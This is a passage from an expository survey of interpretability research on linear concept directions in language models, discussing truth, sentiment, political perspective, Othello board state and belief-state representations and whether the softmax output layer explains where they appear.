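Truth is a useful test case because many true statements have nothing in common except being true. In *Emergence of Linear Truth Encodings in Language Models*, Ravfogel, Yehudai and colleagues (2025) explain how next-token prediction can produce a linear direction for truth. They suppose that true statements tend to appear near other true statements, and false ones near other false ones. A model that detects a false statement can then rely less on what it has memorised when it predicts the next claim.

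The evidence for this pattern comes from 2,913 news articles in which annotators labelled events. About 2.1 per cent of the events with a definite label were labelled certainly false. Two events from the same article were both false about 0.09 per cent of the time, roughly twice the rate expected by chance. But the label applies to events that an article presents as not having happened, so a true sentence such as "The minister did not resign" would count towards the total. The evidence that false statements cluster together is therefore rather weak.

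The artificial data consist of sequences such as "France Paris Germany Berlin". With probability ρ both capitals are correct, and otherwise both are random. If there are many possible answers, knowing which case applies lowers the loss on the second capital by 1 bit on average when ρ is 0.5, and by 0.08 bits when ρ is 0.99.

The simplest model has one attention layer, which averages information from the tokens so far. After training, it adds a vector for "France" that removes a marker for France and adds a marker for the answer Paris. For "Paris" it adds the reverse. With all the weights equal to 1, the two tokens together contribute

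- after "France Paris": (−France + Paris) + (France − Paris) = 0
- after "France Rome": (−France + Paris) + (Italy − Rome), which has length 2

A true statement therefore leaves a shorter vector than a false one. Before normalisation, no linear probe can separate true statements from false ones, for the same reason as in the restaurant review example. A probe's output is one number for the country plus one for the city, so its outputs for "France Paris" and "Italy Rome" add up to the same total as those for "France Rome" and "Italy Paris".

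Normalisation makes truth linearly separable. Suppose the rest of the vector is a single component of size 1 that marks the token's position. After "France Paris", the vector has length 1, so dividing by the length leaves that component at 1. After "France Rome", the length is √5, so the component shrinks to 0.45. A probe that reads only this component can therefore separate true from false. The shorter vector also makes the next prediction more confident. After "France Paris Germany", the score for "Berlin" is clearly higher than the others, while after "France Rome Germany" it ties with the score for "Paris".

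Ravfogel and colleagues prove that a simplified version of this model can learn the required weights in three steps of gradient descent. When they trained all the parameters of a one-layer model at ρ = 0.99, it memorised the correct answers within about 1,000 batches but didn't separate true from false until about 7,500. As in the theory, the separation appeared only after normalisation. At ρ = 1, where the training data contain no false statements, the fully trained model never learned to separate true from false, although the simplified one did.

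In the one-layer model, the unembedding reads the normalised vector, so the direction is still at the output. Yet the log-odds arguments wouldn't predict a truth direction just after "Paris", because the next token is a random country, and knowing whether the previous statement was true doesn't help to predict it. That knowledge helps one token later, when the model predicts the second capital. In some runs with two or three layers, the model encoded truth at the first capital and then copied it to the second country to make this prediction. In those runs, training had produced a truth direction in an earlier layer for use in a later prediction.

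Ravfogel and colleagues saw the same sequence of memorising and then separating in small transformers with feed-forward layers, trained on simple English statements. They also tested Llama-3-8B on statements about the languages people speak. Putting false statements before a sentence made the correct answer less likely, by a factor of about 4.6 in one comparison. At layer 11, adding the difference between the average vectors for true and false statements tended to make the correct answer more likely again, even after misleading statements. This fits the idea that the model uses a truth direction to control how much it relies on memorised facts, but it doesn't show how the model computes that direction. Ravfogel and colleagues think large models are unlikely to use exactly the same mechanism as their small one.

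## Where in the network concept directions are found

Lee and colleagues point out in their September 2026 survey that experiments mostly find concept directions around the middle of the network, where probes tend to be most accurate and steering most effective. If the softmax were the source of these directions, we would expect them to be clearest in the layer just before it. The survey lists this mismatch as an open problem. Skean and colleagues (2025) have proposed reasons why middle layers often give better all-purpose representations of a text, but these reasons don't explain why the representations should be linear.

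The mismatch alone doesn't refute the output-layer explanation. If the later layers were nearly linear, a direction at the output would imply one in earlier layers, where it might be easier to measure. But the explanation would then have to account for details such as which concepts have directions in the middle layers and whether the output layer can read them.

What a study measured also matters. Lee and colleagues distinguish whether a linear representation has formed, which a probe can show, from whether the model uses it, which takes an intervention to show. Suppose a layer writes 1 into some coordinate for French texts and −1 for English ones, and nothing later in the network depends on its sign. A probe for French would be perfectly accurate, but reversing the sign would not change the model's output.

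The results by layer also follow two patterns. According to the survey, probes for the location of places and the release dates of books improve until about halfway through LLaMA-2 and Pythia models and then level off. This plateau is consistent with later layers being nearly linear. The effects of sentiment and detoxification directions instead peak in the middle layers and then decline. *Context Matters* (Agarwal, Navani and Barez, 2025) has the broadest comparison in the survey, covering hallucination, persuasion, pessimism, refusal, sycophancy and truthfulness in Qwen 2.5 7B and LLaMA-2 13B. In a 28-layer model, both probing and steering worked best at layer 15. This fits poorly with the output-layer explanation, though the layer where a direction works best doesn't by itself show where the direction comes from.

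### Truth before anyone asks about it

Marks and Tegmark (2023), in *The Geometry of Truth*, looked for where LLaMA-2-13B stores whether a statement is true. Their prompt gave two statements labeled "TRUE" and "FALSE", then "The city of Chicago is in Canada. This statement is:". They ran the same prompt with "Toronto" in place of "Chicago", copied residual stream vectors from this run into the Chicago run one at a time, and measured the change in the log-odds of "TRUE" against "FALSE".

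Vectors in three places in the prompt had a large effect. Those at the city's name probably identify the city. Those at the end of the prompt already contain the answer, because the output layer decodes them directly into words such as "true". The third group is at the end of the statement and its full stop. Marks and Tegmark think these vectors store whether the statement is true, and they studied them at layer 15 of 40 in the 13-billion-parameter model.

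This part of the study left out the labelled examples, so nothing prompted the model to consider whether a statement was true. True and false statements still separated clearly along the main axes of variation. The token after a full stop normally starts a new sentence and is unlikely to be "true", so it is hard to explain this direction as the output direction for the word "true" appearing in earlier layers. Copying a vector from the Toronto run shows that the model uses the vector, but because the whole vector changed, it doesn't show that the truth direction caused the effect.

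A direction for probable text would be easier to explain from the output layer than a direction for truth. Marks and Tegmark used negated statements to check whether they had found a direction for probable text instead. In the 70-billion-parameter model, truth correlated with log-probability at 0.85 for statements like "The city of Paris is in France". With "not" added, the correlation was −0.63, because the model still assigns a high probability to "France" after "The city of Paris is not in". A probe that only detected probable text would therefore tend to get the negated statements wrong.

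In the early layers of the 13-billion-parameter model, true and false statements about cities separate in opposite directions depending on whether they contain "not". By layer 12 the two directions are roughly at right angles, and in later layers they line up. Marks and Tegmark suggest that the early direction represents a close association between two words, such as "Paris" and "France". If so, the model combines association with negation much as the toy model combined "good" with "not" in the restaurant reviews. The later layers have to compute the shared direction, which the softmax does not produce.

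The directions also depend on model size. In the 13-billion-parameter model, true and false statements of the form "x is larger than y" separate in the opposite direction from those of the form "x is smaller than y", but in the 70-billion-parameter model both kinds separate in a common direction. Both models end in the same softmax, so the softmax cannot explain the difference.

The clearest exception to the middle-layer pattern concerns logic. In *How Language Models Conflate Logical Validity with Plausibility*, Bertolazzi, Pezzelle and Bernardi (2025) asked models whether syllogisms were valid and whether statements were true. They grouped the vectors at the last token before the answer by which answer the model then gave, averaged each group, and used the difference between the two averages as a steering vector. In Qwen2.5-32B, which has 64 layers, steering reversed almost none of the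 answers at early layers and almost all of them at late layers.

This supports the output-layer explanation, because the next token is the answer and the softmax theorems apply almost directly. The method may partly explain the failure at early layers. Bertolazzi and colleagues added each difference at its original length, which is likely to be short before the model has worked out an answer. Their result and the one on truth also come from different positions in the text. The same concept could plausibly peak in the middle layers at a full stop and in the late layers just before the model answers a question about it.

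### Sentiment at a comma

Tigges, Hollinsworth and colleagues (2023), in *Linear Representations of Sentiment in Large Language Models*, went further in testing whether models use a direction. They derived sentiment directions in GPT-2 small and two Pythia models from short, templated film reviews, such as "I thought this movie was incredible, I enjoyed it". One method took the difference between average vectors. Another, distributed alignment search, trained the direction to affect the output log-odds as much as possible.

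They then took 460 pairs of phrases with opposite sentiment from real reviews. At a single layer of Pythia 1.4B, they replaced only the component along the sentiment direction with its value from the other phrase. At the best layer for each method, this reversed the model's judgement in 53.5 per cent of cases with the trained direction, 17.4 per cent with the difference of averages and 0.6 per cent with a random direction. Directions from the template generally transferred best to real reviews near the middle of the model. Tigges and colleagues argue that if sentiment were just a feature of the word vectors, the first or last layer should have done best.

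In GPT-2 small, negation changes the sentiment measured at the negated word as the text passes through the layers. In 27 examples such as "You never fail", that sentiment reversed between layer 1 and layer 10 in 78 to 100 per cent of cases, depending on the method used to find the direction. As with truth, the direction is useful in the middle layers because earlier layers have already combined the words.

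Removing the sentiment direction from the model reduced its above-chance accuracy at classifying reviews by 76 per cent, and removing it only at commas reduced it by 36 per cent. So the model accumulates sentiment information at commas and uses it later, although the word right after a comma often has little to do with sentiment.

Commas suggest why directions might fade towards the end of the network. Attention never reads the final vectors, so anything the model needs later in the text has to be in an earlier layer, and the last layers can drop it. If this explanation is right, a direction should fade when the next token doesn't depend on the concept and persist when it does, as in the syllogisms. One could test this by probing for the same concept in the same texts, once at a comma and once just before the answer. The explanation would also mean that next-token training still produces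 the middle-layer direction, but through predictions at later positions, so the log-odds identity at the current position doesn't explain it.

### Concepts without a word of their own

Political perspective is a harder case for the softmax arguments, because no pair of words expresses it in every sentence. Kim, Evans and Schein (2025), in *Linear Representations of Political Perspective Emerge in Large Language Models*, prompted three 7-billion-parameter models to write statements in the name of 552 US politicians. They trained a separate linear probe on each of a model's 1,024 attention heads (32 in each of 32 layers) to predict how liberal or conservative the politician's voting record was.

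The best heads reached rank correlations of about 0.8 and were mostly in layers 10 to 20, though the best head in the Vicuna model was in layer 24. With shuffled scores, the correlation was about 0.15. To test whether the probes were only detecting memorised facts about politicians, Kim and colleagues applied them without retraining to prompts in the name of 400 news outlets. Combining the 32 best heads gave correlations of 0.80, 0.76 and 0.72 with independent ratings of the outlets' slant.

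Adding the probe directions back into the attention heads shifted the political slant of essays on nine issues. Intervention strength correlated with slant at 0.61 for LLaMA-2 and just under 0.4 for the other two models. Interventions worked in the early to middle layers but had almost no effect from the middle to the last layers.

Steering at the last layer is limited because, under the softmax, adding a vector to f(x) shifts the log-odds between two words by the same amount in every context. A conservative writer would tend to prefer "tighter" to "looser" after "Border controls should be", but "looser" to "tighter" after "Gun controls should be". Any vector that makes the choice between these words more conservative in one sentence therefore makes it more liberal in the other. A last-layer vector could still favor words that have the same political leaning in every context. A vector added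 at a middle layer can do more, because the later layers can combine it with the topic.

The measurement theorem therefore doesn't predict a direction for political perspective, and Kim and colleagues found one in the middle layers, which is evidence against the output being its source. But the argument about "tighter" and "looser" applies only to the last step, so it doesn't fully explain why Kim and colleagues' interventions already failed some layers earlier.

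O'Neill (2025) reports a similar direction for contextual hallucination, meaning statements that the given text doesn't support. A Gemma-2 model read text that another model had written, and a linear probe on its residual stream separated faithful from hallucinated text. The probe beat other methods by 5 to 27 points and performed well in the middle layers of models with 2 to 27 billion parameters. Changing the direction also changed how often the generating model hallucinated. No single next word means "unsupported", so this direction too is hard to derive from word pairs. But the reading model may also assign low probability to unsupported statements, and part of the direction could reflect that. O'Neill also traced the signal to a few feed-forward neurons in late layers, so not all of this evidence supports a middle-layer location.

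### Directions the output layer can read

The output-layer explanation has better evidence for concepts that have words. *Predicting Where Steering Vectors Succeed* (2026) applies the unembedding to intermediate layers, much as the logit lens does, and measures how well this recovers a concept. Across 24 families of binary concepts, the best result at any layer predicted the largest change in probability that steering could achieve, with rank correlations of 0.86 to 0.91 in five models. Even the scores from applying the unembedding to the steering vector alone had correlations of 0.73 to 0.84 with the effect.

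Steering works best on concepts already represented in the coordinates of the output layer. We would expect this because residual connections carry part of the steering vector straight to the final sum. Success is also defined here as raising the probability of particular target tokens, which favors concepts tied to such tokens. The result shows that the output layer affects which directions have a strong effect, but not that the softmax created them.

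Two other results neither support nor count against these explanations. *Do Probing and Steering Favor the Same Directions* (2026) compares a range of directions for three concepts in three models. The direction that reads a concept best never steers it best, and the better steering directions lie closer to the difference between the averages. This held for truthfulness and sentiment in 59 of 60 combinations across layers. The difference between reading and steering directions resembles Park and colleagues' distinction between vectors for reading a concept and vectors for changing it, but it can arise at any layer where vectors vary more in some directions than in others. *Linear Representations of Hierarchical Concepts in Language Models* (2026) shows that a linear map can recover a word's category from the intermediate layers of four models, with accuracy between about 0.5 and 0.9. This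 extends work on hierarchies beyond the unembedding vectors but doesn't explain why the structure is there.

### Choosing the right concept in Othello

In Othello-GPT, the network from the earlier example, finding a linear direction depends on the choice of concept. Nanda and colleagues (2023) could read "mine or yours" almost perfectly at the fourth layer, about halfway through the network, but not "black or white". Someone who had tried only the colors might have concluded that the network doesn't represent the board linearly.

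Probe results also depend on the choice of texts. If we train and test a color probe only on positions where black is to move, "black" and "mine" are the same label, so the color probe should do as well as the ownership probe. Lee and colleagues therefore argue that anyone claiming linearity has to specify the model, the layer, the concept and the data.

Ownership seems the natural concept because the rule for legal moves is the same for both colors. A move is legal if it traps a line of the opponent's pieces between the new piece and another of the player's own. The network has to predict legal moves, so ownership helps with every prediction. But its tokens are squares on the board, and no pair of squares means "mine" and "yours". Whether one square is more likely than another depends on several pieces at once. Predicting legal moves can therefore explain why the network computes ownership,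 but the log-odds between tokens don't explain why it represents ownership as a direction.

### Probabilities or their logarithms

The hidden-concept models predict more specifically that if the vector f(x) is linear in the log-posterior, raising a concept's probability from 0.99 to 0.999 should move the vector much further than raising it from 0.5 to 0.6. The log-odds rise by 2.3 in the first case and 0.4 in the second. If the vector is linear in the probability itself, the second change should move it about eleven times as far as the first.

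The softmax doesn't determine where in the network concept directions are found. In the wedding example, the log-odds of "dress" against "suit" equal the log-odds that the guest is a woman if every guest wears clothes typical of their sex. If only 60 per cent of guests do, the two generally differ.

| Probability of a woman | Log-odds of a woman | Log-odds of "dress", 60% matching | Straight line in the probability |
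|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| 0.7 | 0.85 | 0.160 | 0.162 |
| 0.9 | 2.20 | 0.323 | 0.324 |
| 0.99 | 4.60 | 0.397 | 0.397 |

The token log-odds are always linear in f(x), and here they are also almost exactly linear in the probability of a woman. The output layer therefore favors representing a hidden concept by its probability when each word gives little evidence about the concept, and by the logarithm of that probability when words reveal it.

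Shai and colleagues (2024) studied this kind of representation in *Transformers Represent Belief State Geometry in Their Residual Stream*. They trained small transformers on sequences from hidden Markov models, artificial sources that move at random between hidden states and emit a token at each step. To predict such a sequence well, a model needs the probability of each hidden state given the tokens so far. They call these probabilities the belief state. They found that a linear map could recover them from residual stream vectors, even where the possible belief states formed a fractal.

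This evidence favors probabilities over log-posteriors, at least in these small models. It doesn't contradict the log-odds identity, since weakly informative tokens can produce the same pattern. A fair comparison would fit both versions and include extreme probabilities, because log-odds are nearly linear in probability between 0.3 and 0.7, which makes the two versions hard to distinguish in that range.

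The output-layer explanation has more trouble with belief states that give the same next-token probabilities but different probabilities for later tokens. The model can predict the next token without the final vector distinguishing these states. In such a case, Shai and colleagues found the geometry spread over several layers instead of in the last one. This agrees with the evidence from commas that earlier layers keep information needed for later predictions.

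Larger models also seem to represent hidden variables that they infer from examples. In *Latent Concept Disentanglement in Transformer-Based Language Models*, Hong, Vasudeva and colleagues (2026) gave models tasks that depend on an unstated number and found low-dimensional subspaces whose geometry reflects that number. This fits the idea that language models infer hidden concepts, but it doesn't distinguish between probabilities and logarithms or show that the softmax is the cause.

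### From a country to its capital

Relations between things offer a direct test of whether linearity at the output reaches back to earlier layers. Hernandez and colleagues (2024) tried to go from the vector of a subject, such as a country, to the vector of the related object, such as its capital, with one linear map for the whole relation. In the form that Lee and colleagues give, the object's vector at the last layer is

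h(object) = W h(subject) + b

where h(subject) comes from an intermediate layer. If this holds for every country, each pair of capitals has a direction in the country's vector. To find it, we multiply the difference between the two capitals' unembedding vectors by the transpose of W, as with the tuned lens. The later layers then behave linearly for this one relation.

Hernandez and colleagues found that a linear map works well for countries and their capitals but not for companies and their CEOs, even though the models had learned both relations well. The log-odds between two CEOs are just as linear in f(x) as the log-odds between two capitals, so linearity at the output is not enough to produce linearity in an earlier layer.

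Merullo and colleagues (2025) found that linear maps in GPT-J and OLMo 7B tended to exist for relations whose subjects and objects often appear together in the training text, and to be missing where they rarely do. How often two words occur together is not part of any of the softmax arguments, but the explanations of word analogies are based on it. Lee and colleagues caution that this is a correlation and that frequency may not be the only factor. Capitals, for example, also change less often than chief executives. A stronger test would be to train two models on the same facts and vary only how often each pair appears.

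### Curves at the last layer

Lee and colleagues also observe that studies reporting nonlinear representations found them most often at the last layer. The pattern is weak because their table lists only four nonlinear representations in transformers: circles for days and months in intermediate layers, a spiral for numbers in two-digit addition, another spiral for the periodic table, and clusters for handwritten digits and the token "an".

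The softmax can require a curve at the last layer, so finding one there is not necessarily evidence against the softmax arguments. If the unembedding vectors for 1, 2 and 3 lay on a line in that order, no context could make 2 the model's top prediction. The same would be true of "monarch" if its vector lay on the line between those for "king" and "queen".

The problem disappears if the line bends. Let the unembedding vector for a number n be (n, −n²/2) and let the context vector be (m, 1), where m is the number the model expects. The logit is then

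mn − n²/2

which is highest when n equals m. For m = 2, the logits of 1, 2 and 3 are 1.5, 2 and 1.5. The token vectors lie on a parabola, but a linear probe can still read m from the first coordinate of the context vector.

This example violates the premise that differences between tokens are parallel. Going from 1 to 2 adds (1, −1.5), while going from 2 to 3 adds (1, −2.5). For concepts with several ordered values, such as numbers or dates, the output layer can therefore work against the parallel differences that Park and colleagues' theorems assume.
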